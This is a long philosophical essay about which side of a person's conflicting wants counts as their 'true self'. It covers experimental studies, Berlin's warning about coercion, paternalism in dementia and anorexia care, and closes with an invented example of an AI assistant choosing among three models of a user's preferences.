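Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies. A mother who can't bear to hand her sick, screaming child to a doctor may be wrong to give in to her feelings. He recommends that people test their principles against their sympathies and revise a principle if they can't bear what it leads to. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, stopped believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country after seeing men die in the First World War. Bennett also thinks principles protect people from acting badly when they are angry, depressed or self-centred and feel little sympathy.

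Bennett uses "sympathy" to mean feeling for another person, so the landlord can check whether his unease is a feeling for anyone. If it isn't, he has much less reason to let it overrule his principle than Huck had to let his concern for Jim overrule his. This test is useful, but it won't catch every prejudice. The landlord might feel sorry for an elderly neighbour who would be upset by the new tenants. Huck also pitied both Jim and Miss Watson, whom he thought of as a "poor old woman" he was treating meanly. To see that his pity for Jim mattered more, he needed to ask what each of them stood to lose, and whether Miss Watson had any right to what she would lose.

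Huck notices that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, decides there is no use in learning to do right, and resolves to do whatever comes handiest from then on. Bennett expects this to turn out well because Huck's sympathies are so broad and kind. But Holton points out that near the end of the novel, Huck goes along with his friend Tom Sawyer's callous and unnecessary scheme at Jim's expense. Holton doubts that these chapters are a careful portrait of Huck. If they are, Huck needed a principle at that point, but the only ones he had learned were those of a society that kept slaves.

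## Do people place the true self wherever they see something good?

Readers tend to see Huck's concern for Jim as the real Huck. They would probably be slower to see the landlord's unease about a family of another religion as the real landlord, though he also acted on a feeling that went against his principles. The obvious difference is that most readers approve of Huck's feeling and disapprove of the landlord's. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to test whether approval generally affects which part of a person people call the true self.

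The American philosopher Joshua Knobe introduced this research to newspaper readers in 2011 with the case of Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure". Pierpont was gay himself and constantly fought urges he thought were sinful. According to Alexandre Erler's post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Knobe thought most of the public would place Pierpont's real self in his desires, while most philosophers would place it in his values and commitments. Knobe suspected that neither answer described the ordinary idea of a true self, which seemed to him to involve a judgment about what sort of life is worth living.

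### Two stories about Mark

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 130 people read about men whose behaviour had changed. Some read about improvements, such as a deadbeat father becoming a loving one, and others read about the reverse. Participants were more likely to say that a man's true self had emerged when he had improved than when he had become worse. In the second study, 201 people described themselves as liberal or conservative and rated changes that one side or the other would welcome. Each group tended to see more of the true self in changes that suited its own politics.

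Both results held up when Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the two studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. They measured the effects with partial eta squared, the share of variation in answers associated with one factor once other factors are set aside. The effect of improvement fell from 0.39 to 0.20, which is still large. The effect of politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35, perhaps partly because participants could now call themselves independent instead of having to pick a side.

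The wording of the first study may have contributed to its result. Participants chose between the true self, "the deepest, most essential aspect of his being", and a surface self consisting of "the things that he learned from society or others". They could also answer "none of the above". Anyone who thinks people pick up bad habits from bad company would choose the surface self for a man who got worse, even without a general view about human goodness.

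These two studies also can't show whether people identify the self with reason or feeling, since a man may become a better father out of love or because he thinks he ought to. The third study could, because it used two stories about a man who, rather like Pierpont, has feelings that conflict with his beliefs. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and coaches people to resist same-sex attraction, but is attracted to men himself. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and coaches people to resist negative feelings about it, but has such feelings himself. Faraci and Shoemaker quote both stories in full.

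A liberal who reads only the first story and says that Mark's attraction is the real him may be favouring feelings over beliefs, or may see nothing wrong with being gay. The second story separates these explanations. People who think the self is reason should choose Mark's belief in both stories, and people who think it is feeling should choose his feeling in both. If people choose whatever they approve of, liberals should choose the feeling in the first story and the belief in the second, and conservatives should do the opposite. The table gives the results as percentages, some of them approximate. The last column is the percentage left over from the other answers, so it includes everyone who chose Mark's belief alone.

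| Participants | Mark's feeling | Feeling alone | Both | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Attraction to men | 57 | 30 | 13 |
| Liberals | Negative feeling about same-sex couples | 38 | 43 | 19 |
| Conservatives | Attraction to men | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| Conservatives | Negative feeling about same-sex couples | 68 | 20 | 12 |

Whether people approve of a feeling clearly affects whether they place the true self in it. Conservatives were far more willing to place Mark's true self in his feeling alone when the feeling was aversion, and liberals were more willing when it was attraction. But people also favoured feelings in general. Among liberals who read about Mark's aversion, 38% placed his true self in that feeling alone, while at most 19% placed it in the tolerant belief they presumably shared. The idea that the self is reason had little support in any of the four groups.

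Later summaries make the result sound simpler than it was. In their 2017 review, Strohminger and colleagues write that someone who thinks gay urges are wrong will say that the desire to resist them represents the true self. But in the study itself, about 68% of conservatives counted Mark's attraction as at least part of his true self. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this third study, partly because it involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing topic in the United States. Unfortunately, the evidence is thinner for this study, which bears most directly on reason and feeling.

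### The good self deep down

Strohminger and colleagues conclude from many such experiments that people think of the true self as moral and also as good. When researchers ask which changes would most alter who someone is, people pick changes to moral traits over changes to memory, perception or preferences. Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages moral capacities, report more change "deep down" in their relative than families of Alzheimer's patients do. People are also reluctant to take a drug that would make them kinder but happy to take one that would help them concentrate. But this evidence is mostly about what would make someone a different person, which isn't quite the same question as which side of a conflict is really theirs.

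People normally judge themselves more generously than they judge other people, but they say that strangers' true selves are good too. Researchers have removed this tendency only by telling participants outright that someone's true self is bad. People with high psychopathy scores are a partial exception, since they don't treat moral traits as the most important part of who someone is. The review explains this by proposing that people assign to the true self whatever they themselves value.

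The belief also affects how people assign praise and blame. People blame a man less for smashing a car window in a rage than for doing it calmly. But they praise him just as much for giving his coat to a homeless man when he is overcome by sympathy as when he is calm. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) found that people see the sympathy, but not the rage, as part of his true self.

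The review tentatively attributes the belief in a good true self to psychological essentialism, the tendency to suppose that things have a hidden essence that makes them what they are. People seem to think of essences as good, for reasons that nobody has fully explained. Another possible explanation is that people find it comforting to believe that everyone is good underneath. However, comfort would not easily explain why participants make similar judgments about nations, rock bands and academic conferences, which they think keep more of their identity when they improve than when they get worse.

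### Is this only an American habit?

De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, tested whether believing that the true self is good depends on being optimistic or American. They gave 280 Americans stories of moral change and a questionnaire about their faith in people, with items like "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people". Misanthropes were more pessimistic about the characters' future behavior but still saw the true self more in improvements than in deteriorations. The researchers then compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to understand themselves more through their relationships. The effect had the same direction and a similar size in all four countries.

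Several anthropologists and philosophers were unconvinced. The International Cognition & Culture Institute hosted an online discussion of the 2017 review, the *'True self' Journal Club*. One commentator there objected that evidence about the importance of moral traits bears only indirectly on whether people everywhere distinguish a true self from the rest of the self. Radu Umbres pointed out that the foreign samples were college-educated. He also doubted that people who despise the Roma or the Jews think of them as good deep down.

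In *Nina Strohminger's response*, Strohminger agreed that nobody had shown the idea to be universal and claimed only that it was robust across several cultures. She argued that the lack of a cultural difference about the true self is informative, because studies of college-educated people do find cultural differences in how they think about the self in general. She also cited then-unpublished data in which thinking about outsiders' true selves made people less hostile to them, but she accepted that some despised groups might be exceptions.

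Her argument about college samples is good, but it doesn't fully answer the first objection. If a researcher asks a student in Singapore how far a man is being true to the deepest part of himself, the student will give a number. That doesn't show the student would have thought about him in those terms if nobody had asked.

### Sandra's three conflicts

Philosophers who follow Frankfurt would say that an unwilling addict's craving isn't truly his because he wants not to be moved by it. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that people share this intuition for a different reason. In his first case, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think her craving lies outside her true self. In the second, she feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes it would go away, because her friends use heroin and she would fit in better if she did too. She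 rejects the aversion just as she rejected the craving, but people tend to think the aversion belongs to her true self.

In both cases, people place Sandra's true self in the part of her that steers her away from heroin. Knobe says that philosophers who want to know whether second-order desires matter should therefore use a case in which neither option seems better. In his third case, Sandra is a student who keeps staying up at night to read about one subject. On reflection, she always concludes that she should concentrate on another, and she wants to stop wanting the first. Knobe reports that most people place her true self with the subject she stays up reading about. He suspects that philosophers linked the self to reflection because, in ordinary life, the urges people reject on reflection are usually bad.

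The reversed case changes Sandra's motive as well as her feeling about heroin. The addict wants to be rid of her craving because of what heroin does to her life, while the other Sandra wants to be rid of her aversion so that her friends will accept her. Rogers would distrust any wish that came from wanting acceptance. Watson could add that this Sandra doesn't seem to value using heroin at all. A better test would give her a serious reason for rejecting a good feeling, as Huck had. The third case may not be neutral, since many people think it's good to study what one loves.

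Even so, Knobe has weakened one of Frankfurt's best examples, the unwilling addict. If people would say that a craving for heroin is not part of anyone's true self, then their saying so about this addict gives little support to the theory that he disowns the craving by forming a higher-order desire. Frankfurt might still be right, but he would need cases in which readers have no preference about which desire the person acts on.

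### The benefit of the doubt

Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people always presume others to be good. They had asked people about Tom, a white racist who believes he has a duty to humiliate people who aren't white. In some versions, he grew up in New Orleans, where his family taught him to respect everyone, and he became a racist as an adult. In others, he grew up on an isolated island where people taught him to be racist. One day he sees a black man trip and fall. He either acts on his beliefs and spits on the man, or goes against them and helps him up. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much blame or praise he deserved.

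| Tom's upbringing | Blame for spitting | Praise for helping |
|---|---|---|
| Taught to respect everyone | 6.68 | 4.28 |
| Taught racism | 5.40 | 5.40 |

In a new study with 307 people, Faraci and Shoemaker also asked how much each act expressed Tom's true self. Participants thought the spitting expressed it less when Tom had a racist upbringing, but the upbringing had no such effect on their ratings of the helping. These ratings statistically accounted for some of the pattern in praise and blame. The difference in praise was less reliable than in the first study, so it's safer to say that a bad upbringing doesn't reduce credit than to say that it increases credit.

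This supports the idea of a good true self, but people were very ready to blame the Tom who had every chance to know better, and they praised him only moderately for being kind. If they had assumed he was good deep down, his kindness should have seemed more his own than his cruelty. Faraci and Shoemaker could not rule out that participants thought spitting was much worse than helping was good. They propose instead that people give others the benefit of the doubt when something outside the person could explain a bad act. An upbringing on a racist island can explain Tom's spitting, and an overwhelming emotion can explain a smashed window. When no such explanation is available, people conclude that the person really is like that.

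This proposal also fits the stories about Mark. Conservatives can think that unruly emotions have overwhelmed his convictions, and liberals can think that he hasn't escaped what his church taught him. If the proposal is right, people often say "that wasn't really him" to be lenient, not because they have discovered something about his mind. Faraci and Shoemaker note that all these participants were judging strangers who had done nothing to them, so they had nothing to lose by being lenient. Someone directly affected, such as the man on the ground in Tom's story, might have been less lenient.

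### The debunking argument

These findings suggest an argument against relying on judgments about the true self:

1. People who say which side of a conflict is really someone often treat this as a fact about that person, and as a reason for the person to act on that side.
2. When liberals and conservatives read the same description of Mark, their own values affect where they place his true self.
3. Mark is the same in both cases, so the difference between their verdicts can't come from anything about him.
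4. To the extent that a verdict depends on the judge's values, it is therefore no independent evidence about the person.
5. Anyone who already thinks that a want is good gains no further reason to favour it by adding that it is the person's true self.

Suppose a father thinks his daughter should leave her convent, and says the lively girl who loved dancing is the real her. He may be right that she should leave. But if he calls that girl the real one because he prefers her, his claim about her real self only repeats his preference. This mistake matters more when he has power over her.

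Strohminger and colleagues go further and call the true self a fiction, because it is subjective and because people hold on to the idea against all the evidence, for example by insisting that a thoroughly nasty man is good underneath. Strohminger later said that she and her colleagues would have preferred to stay neutral and argued that it was a fiction only because their editor insisted, though she was glad afterwards that they had.

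The argument doesn't justify such a strong conclusion. Whether a football fan thinks a player dived depends partly on which team the fan supports, but also on what the player did. Likewise, people's values explain some of the difference between their verdicts about Mark, but those verdicts may also depend on something in him. The argument does show that feeling sure about who someone really is doesn't settle the question, especially when we like the answer.

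### Two replies

A philosopher can reply that a bias in ordinary judgment doesn't refute a theory, just as people's mistakes in estimating probabilities don't refute probability theory. Erler similarly argues that if Knobe is right about the ordinary idea of the true self, that idea is inadequate. What fundamentally characterises a person is a separate question from what others value in them, and a person's true self might include being a racist or an opportunist. Theories that place the self in a person's commitments, or in their stable and unchosen desires, can at least avoid the bias if their defenders apply them consistently, but those defenders must then accept that being true to oneself sometimes means doing something they would deplore.

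This is right, but it weakens the support for some theories. Kant said that even a scoundrel believes he is the better person he wishes to be. The experiments suggest that this may well be true of many scoundrels, because people think they are good deep down whatever they have done. The scoundrel's belief is therefore poor evidence that the proper self is the moral one. Rogers's confidence that the deepest part of his clients was trustworthy has the same weakness, because a therapist with an ordinary belief in the good true self would have come away with that impression even if it was wrong. Kant's argument from the standpoint of someone making a decision doesn't rest on such impressions, and neither does Rogers's point that the student could keep wanting medicine only by ignoring how it felt.

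The other reply is that people may see the true self as good because it does tend to be good. Brent Strickland defends a version of this in the International Cognition & Culture Institute's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?* He suggests that "true self" refers to whichever of a person's desires aim at a meaningful life. People could be wrong about much else concerning the true self and still be talking about something real, as the Vikings were when they talked about lightning but thought Thor threw it. Strickland thinks researchers could study these desires by asking people what makes their lives meaningful or what they regret when they are dying. He cites an Australian nurse, Bronnie Ware, whose patients regretted working too much, chasing money and not spending more time with friends and family. If most people's deepest desires are decent, an observer who knows little about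 someone might reasonably guess that the person shares the observer's morals.

Strohminger was open to a limited version of this, though she would drop the term "true self". The evidence for it is slight, because one nurse's recollections may not be representative and dying people may say what they think they ought to regret. A meaningful life also needn't be a good one, since a man can find great meaning in a feud. The larger problem is that the reply doesn't help people identify Mark's true self. Even if it tends towards the good, they still have to know whether it is good for him to love men. Liberals and conservatives disagree about that, so at least one group will misread him.

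### Both sides of Mark Pierpont

Many participants refused to choose between Mark's belief and his feeling, and Erler thinks they were right. In his view, Pierpont's religious convictions and his desire for men both define who he really is. He compares Pierpont to a shy person who badly wants company. It makes little sense to ask whether she is really shy or really sociable, because she is both. Noah Millman, in a reply to Knobe quoted on Andrew Sullivan's blog *The Dish* in 2011, guessed that Pierpont would say the real him was "the one in conflict". Millman thought this made Pierpont's situation tragic.

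Millman added that Pierpont's desires didn't come from the devil and his repression didn't come from society, because both came from him. This oversimplifies the repression. Pierpont's church had taught him that his desires were sinful, and Rogers would want to know whether he had ever compared that teaching with his own experience. But Pierpont had also preached the teaching, built his work around it and fought himself over it, so by then it was hardly something that merely happened in him. He has reason to examine it again because he learned it from his church, but that doesn't mean it was never his.

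If both sides are his, "be true to yourself" doesn't help him decide what to do, because he would be true to himself either way. Erler accepts this and gives up the idea that the true self can guide anyone's choices on its own. He would reserve the word "authenticity" for being true to the valuable parts of oneself. This usefully makes explicit the value judgment that participants were making without noticing. It also means that Pierpont has to ask whether there is anything wrong with loving a man. If there isn't, he should stop fighting his desires, even though the convictions that made him fight them were just as much his own.

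## When may others act on what a person "really" wants?

Pierpont had to settle his conflict himself. But parents, doctors and governments often act for other people, and when they override what someone says they want, they sometimes claim to serve what that person really wants. The Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought a tyrant could use this claim to justify almost anything.

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguishes two meanings of freedom. Negative freedom is the area in which a person can act without other people interfering. Positive freedom is being one's own master. Berlin thinks the wish for self-mastery is harmless at first but has often led, through bad reasoning, to a defence of coercion. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

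1. People want to be their own masters and nobody's slaves.
2. They notice that they can also be slaves to their passions. When they resist a passion, they are aware of one part of themselves that rules and another that it brings to heel.
3. They call the ruling part their reason, their "higher nature" or their real self, and they think the rest needs discipline.
4. Other people can sometimes justify coercing them for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed.
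5. The people doing the coercing then go further and claim that the real selves of those they coerce already want this goal, whatever they say or feel.
6. If that is true, nobody is being forced into anything. Those who resist are getting what they truly chose, and are free even while they struggle.

Some thinkers also treat the real self as something larger than the individual, such as a church, a nation or a state, which can then overrule its members in the name of what they really want.

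Berlin accepts that coercing someone for their own good may sometimes benefit them and even leave them freer. He objects to equating what a person would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation". Suppose ministers make motorcyclists wear helmets. They can argue that helmets save lives, and that most riders would agree after a night in a casualty ward. But if they say that every rider has already chosen a helmet deep down, they no longer have to justify forcing anyone to wear one.

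### Which theories are open to this?

Kant's proper self is a clear case of a ruling part that disciplines the rest. But Kant thinks that people act well only if they adopt the right maxim themselves, and nobody can force them to do that. This counts against claiming that people already want what others impose on them, though a Kantian may be tempted to claim it too, because Kant thinks everyone's rational will wills the moral law. In an essay of 1793, he called a paternal government, which treats its citizens as children, the greatest despotism imaginable.

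A simple Humean view has no ruling part, so Berlin's argument applies less to it. But few Humeans treat all wants alike. Williams's gin drinker is about to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Someone who snatches the glass away can fairly say that the drinker wanted gin, and the drinker will agree as soon as he smells the petrol. Frankfurt gives one part of a person, their higher-order volitions, the right to disown another part, which is closer to what worried Berlin. In *Against Rationalism*, Rosen finds the same ideal of self-mastery in Kant, in Frankfurt and even in utilitarians, who want people to choose the greatest advantage instead of giving in to the nearest desire.

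Rogers thought people should be guided by the whole organism rather than ruled by reason. But he also believed that people can be wrong for years about what they want, and others could use that belief to justify interfering. A cult leader could tell a recruit that her love for her parents is introjected, or absorbed from others, and that her true feelings are for the group. Rogers guarded against this by refusing to interpret his clients' feelings for them. However, this restraint was part of his practice, and someone could accept his theory without adopting it.

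Defenders of all three views can reply that a theory of the self doesn't entitle anyone to enforce it. A theory may identify which of a woman's motives should decide what she does. But even if her neighbour correctly concludes that she really wants to leave her husband, he needs another argument to show that he may make her leave.

This is a good reply, and Berlin's argument does not refute any account of what the self is. But most people also believe that they should respect what others really want. Anyone who combines that belief with a theory on which real wants are hidden has a reason to ignore the wants people express. Leaving others alone is also not always possible. A doctor with an unconscious patient has to do something, and "what would he have wanted?" seems the right question to ask.

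### The fully informed adviser

The American philosopher Peter Railton developed a careful version of that question in two 1986 papers. He proposed that what is good for a person depends on what they would want under improved conditions. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has the same constitution but knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

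Railton asks what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, not what the informed version would want for himself. This matters because information changes what people need. A man who knew Lisbon perfectly would not want a map of it, but he would want his lost and ignorant self to have one.

Railton was explaining what is good for people, not when others may coerce them. His account also avoids Berlin's charge if people state it honestly, because it implies only that Lonnie would want clear fluids if he knew more. Lonnie actually wants milk, and someone who takes it away is overriding him, perhaps with good reason.

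David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare whole lives, the adviser must know what each would be like to live, and that reading about them isn't enough. But experience of one life can spoil the adviser's grasp of another. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing what the outside world offers, and an adviser who had already lived as a Manhattan stockbroker could not experience that. He could live each life with his memories of the others blocked, then get them all back at the end. But he would then be looking back on the Amish life with a stockbroker's memories, and it is unclear why his impression of it should be accurate. Sobel also worried that an adviser who knew so much might see our ordinary lives as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

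Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the problem goes beyond memory, because people appreciate a life through a particular temperament. A sociable person may be unable to see the pleasures of a hermit's life, and someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have a personality unlike either. Even if that person were very wise, it isn't obvious why someone shy should adopt her preferences.

These objections are convincing about choices between whole lives, but much less so about Lonnie's choice to drink milk. His adviser can know that he needs clear fluids without having experienced other ways of life. Idealised preferences are most reliable when the correction is small, the person's aim is clear, and they would probably accept the correction within minutes of hearing it. Rogers's student was not in that position. Telling him more facts about medicine would not have shown whether he would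 prefer being a doctor or an artist after living both lives.

### The rational agent inside

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein try to put idealised preferences to practical use in *Nudge* (2008). They recommend arranging options so that people choose better, "as judged by themselves". For instance, a cafeteria manager knows that customers tend to take whatever she displays most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein think she should give the most prominent place to the food that will make her customers best off. They judge this by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

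Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, correcting the faults would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But the economists describe only the faults and never explain what kind of thinking would produce those preferences.

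The paper describes an experiment in which researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much money they would give it up for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $7.12 for those who already had it and $3.12 for those who didn't. Being told that one owns a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, though the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

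In another study, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose just after lunch, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. A hungry person may understand hunger better than a full one does, so picking an apple after lunch does not necessarily show what a worker really wants.

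Infante and his co-authors then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has perfect knowledge, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him overall, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front. Joe may therefore have no real preference for the manager to serve.

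*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends *Nudge* on this point. It argues that economists can do without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to any special process of reasoning. This may well remove the inner agent. But consistency alone doesn't settle how much the mug is worth to the students, because it would be satisfied whether they all valued it at $7.12 or at $3.12.

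Infante and his co-authors allow that some mistakes are obvious. Energy companies often sell the same gas at different prices, and a customer who pays too much because the tariffs confused him has not shown a preference for paying more. They also accept that a professional may have to adjust someone's preferences in order to act. If a patient gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments and is now unconscious, his doctor can adjust the answers until they are consistent enough to guide a decision. Infante and his co-authors call this "regularisation" and don't object to it as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have uncovered preferences the patient had all along. Avoiding that claim is a modest change in wording, but it keeps the doctor responsible for the adjustment.

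### A directive and a happy patient

Dementia makes this harder, because the patient is awake and may want something she once told everyone to refuse her. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to jump around in them at random, and she painted the same simple picture repeatedly. A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what her doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. Suppose she now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

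Dworkin thinks the doctors should respect the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a novel, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. For example, a woman might think it matters that she is a loyal friend, or that her children don't remember her as helpless. In his view, autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by such convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her earlier decision should govern.

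The American law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Dworkin gives advance directives too much weight. People who sign them usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't reconsider. Many people also take life as it comes and don't think of it as a story with a proper ending. Dresser thinks Margo's present interests should count, and antibiotics plainly serve those interests.

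The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that both sides underestimate many patients. She thinks people can value something even if they can't survey their whole lives. A patient may think she would be wrong to stop caring about it, or feel ashamed when she falls short. Jaworska describes a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who took pride in helping with a research project, which he thought more worthwhile than the games at his day centre. The value was his own, although he needed other people to work out how to act on it.

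In a less drastic case, a lifelong vegetarian wrote in her care plan that she must never eat meat. She now has dementia, and at lunch she keeps reaching for her neighbour's sausages. Dworkin's argument supports following the care plan, while Dresser's supports giving her a sausage. Jaworska would want to know whether the woman still values being a vegetarian. If she puts the sausage down in distress when someone tells her what it is, the carers should help her avoid meat. If she eats it happily, she may have lost the value, or she may not have understood what she was told.

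Jaworska's approach is the most useful of the three because it depends on something carers can observe. It won't settle Margo's case if she has pleasures but no longer values anything. Dworkin would then say that her earlier values still govern. That is plausible for some instructions, such as what to do with her letters. It is much harder to accept as a reason to let her die of a curable illness when she is content and the only objection to her living comes from her earlier values.

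### "Two of you inside"

In anorexia nervosa, both sides of the conflict are present at the same time. A patient may refuse food at a dangerously low weight while fully understanding what her doctors tell her. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents to find out which aspects of patients' thinking processes and values might affect their competence to refuse treatment.

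Several of the same researchers later interviewed 29 women at clinics in the south of England. They had not planned to ask about identity. According to TherapyToronto's *Anorexia nervosa study finds presence of inner conflicts over the 'real' self*, almost all of the women nevertheless talked about an authentic self, and for almost all of them its relationship to their anorexia was a significant issue. Many saw anorexia as separate from who they really were, and some described a power struggle. Medical Xpress (2011) quotes K, a 36-year-old who said there were two of her inside, the anorexia and "the real me, the logic part of me".

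Clinicians often teach patients to separate themselves from the illness, and some of these women may have learned to talk this way in treatment, so K's remark is not good evidence about the self, even though it sounds like Kant. The researchers thought the separation might help patients recover, but a belief can help without being true. Other patients feel that anorexia is part of who they are. In *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, four participants had trouble saying what they valued. One of them, Shauna, described wearing two masks, one for the eating disorder and one for "the other side", and unlike K, she could not find her real self on either side of the conflict.

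Doctors can justify treating some patients without deciding whether a person's true self is their reason or their wants. As *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* points out, some people with anorexia wish to recover but can't make that choice or act on it. Feeding them helps them do what they say they want. It is harder to justify treating a patient who sincerely values being thin more than staying alive.

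One proposal is that such a preference is a "pathological value", which belongs to the disorder and not to the patient. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* sets out the case for this, which is that the illness causes the value and the value is likely to fade when the illness does. The main difficulty, which the review also describes, is that some patients' identities seem to change permanently. A woman who became ill at 13 and is now 40 may have no earlier adult self to compare with her present one. Knowing that an illness caused a value doesn't help much either, because a man who nearly died of cancer may care more about his children ever afterwards, and nobody thinks that value belongs to the cancer.

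*The ability to value* objects that when doctors find a patient incompetent because of her values, they are deciding which values are correct. It proposes asking about her ability to value instead. This seems a better test, since starvation may damage that ability. One woman in the study of personal values thought her very low weight might be why she was so confused about her values.

Doctors disagree about whether patients with anorexia have the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, described a case to 53 physicians in Japan, 85 in the United Kingdom and 85 in the United States, all of whom treated eating disorders. In Japan, 23% believed that patients with anorexia lack this capacity, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States. Those who believed this put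 significantly more weight on pathological values. A patient's right to refuse treatment may therefore depend partly on which doctor she sees.

### Safeguards

The best answer to Berlin is to get the person's permission in advance. A woman who has recovered from anorexia could write that if her weight falls below a certain point, her doctors should feed her even if she objects. They would not have to guess what her hidden self wanted, because she would have told them. But many patients never write anything, and Margo's case shows that people can sign instructions without understanding the state they are signing for. Doctors also have to judge when the person was fit to give permission. If the same woman wrote a second document during a relapse, forbidding anyone to feed her, they would have to decide which one to follow, which would bring back the disagreement they had hoped to avoid.

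Doctors can also prefer the option that leaves the most room to change course. If they feed a starving patient for six weeks, she can still refuse food later, when she can think more clearly, but she can't reconsider if they let her die. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) cites research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion afterwards. The chance to change course is a strong argument for short, life-saving treatment. It is a weaker argument for treatment that goes on for years, because a patient can't get those years back and may never trust a doctor again.

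Later approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the treatment may have produced it. Rosen retells Augustine's story of Alypius, a law student in Rome who detested gladiatorial games. His friends dragged him to the amphitheatre. He kept his eyes shut until the crowd roared, then looked, and was soon yelling with everyone else. He kept going back and took other people with him. If later approval were enough, his friends would have been right to drag him there, and could even have said they were freeing the real Alypius. A patient's gratitude is better evidence than Alypius's enthusiasm if she can explain what was wrong with her earlier view and would have been free to say she still held it.

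A third protection is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to intervene. Because people tend to place the true self where they see something good, a doctor who is sure that her patient's real self wants to eat should look for evidence that would convince someone with no opinion about thinness. For example, the patient may have asked for help last month, or may keep making plans for a degree that she won't live to start. But this protection fails if the burden is too easy to meet. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that some capacity assessments are circular because assessors presume that a patient with anorexia lacks capacity. They would then count anything she said in her own defence as a symptom.

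The burden of proof also depends on the assumption that doing nothing is neutral, which is often true when the person can look after herself. But Margo's doctors have no neutral option, because they override her directive if they give her antibiotics and her present interests if they don't. The vegetarian's carer has the same problem at each lunch, since she has to serve something, and either beans or a sausage would go against something the woman has told her.

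## What should an AI system learn from a person whose wants conflict?

A program that chooses what to show someone on a screen in the evening is much like the carer who must serve either beans or a sausage. It has to show something, and whatever it shows will suit some of the person's wants better than others. Researchers call the underlying task value learning, which means inferring what people value from what they do and say so that an AI system can act on it.

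In an invented example, Leah comes home each evening and either watches videos or plays the violin. Over 30 nights, she watches videos on 20 and plays on 10. Every morning, her AI assistant asks how many nights of videos out of 30 would be right, and she always says five. It also asks how she feels on a scale from 0 to 10. Her average is 4 after a night of videos and 7 after a night of playing the violin.

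### Three policies from one month

The assistant could trust Leah's choices. A common model, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people mostly choose what they value but make random errors, so that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Leah chooses videos twice as often as music, so on this model videos are worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more to her than music. An assistant that tries to give her as much value as possible will then start a video every night, even though she chose music on ten nights, because the model treats those ten choices as errors. The assistant could instead assume that she likes variety and keep to 20 nights of videos and 10 of music, but nothing in the count of nights favours that assumption.

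If the assistant follows her considered judgment, it will plan five nights of videos and hide them on the other 25. If it goes by how she feels afterwards, it will add up the morning ratings. Last month's total was (20 × 4) + (10 × 7) = 150. Her own target of five nights would give (5 × 4) + (25 × 7) = 195, and music every night would give 30 × 7 = 210, so the assistant will suggest music every night and drop even the five nights of videos she approves of.

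| What the assistant trusts | What it treats as a mistake | Nights of videos it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | The 10 nights of music | 30 |
| Her considered judgment | 15 of the 20 nights of videos | 5 |
| How she feels afterwards | All 20 nights of videos | 0 |

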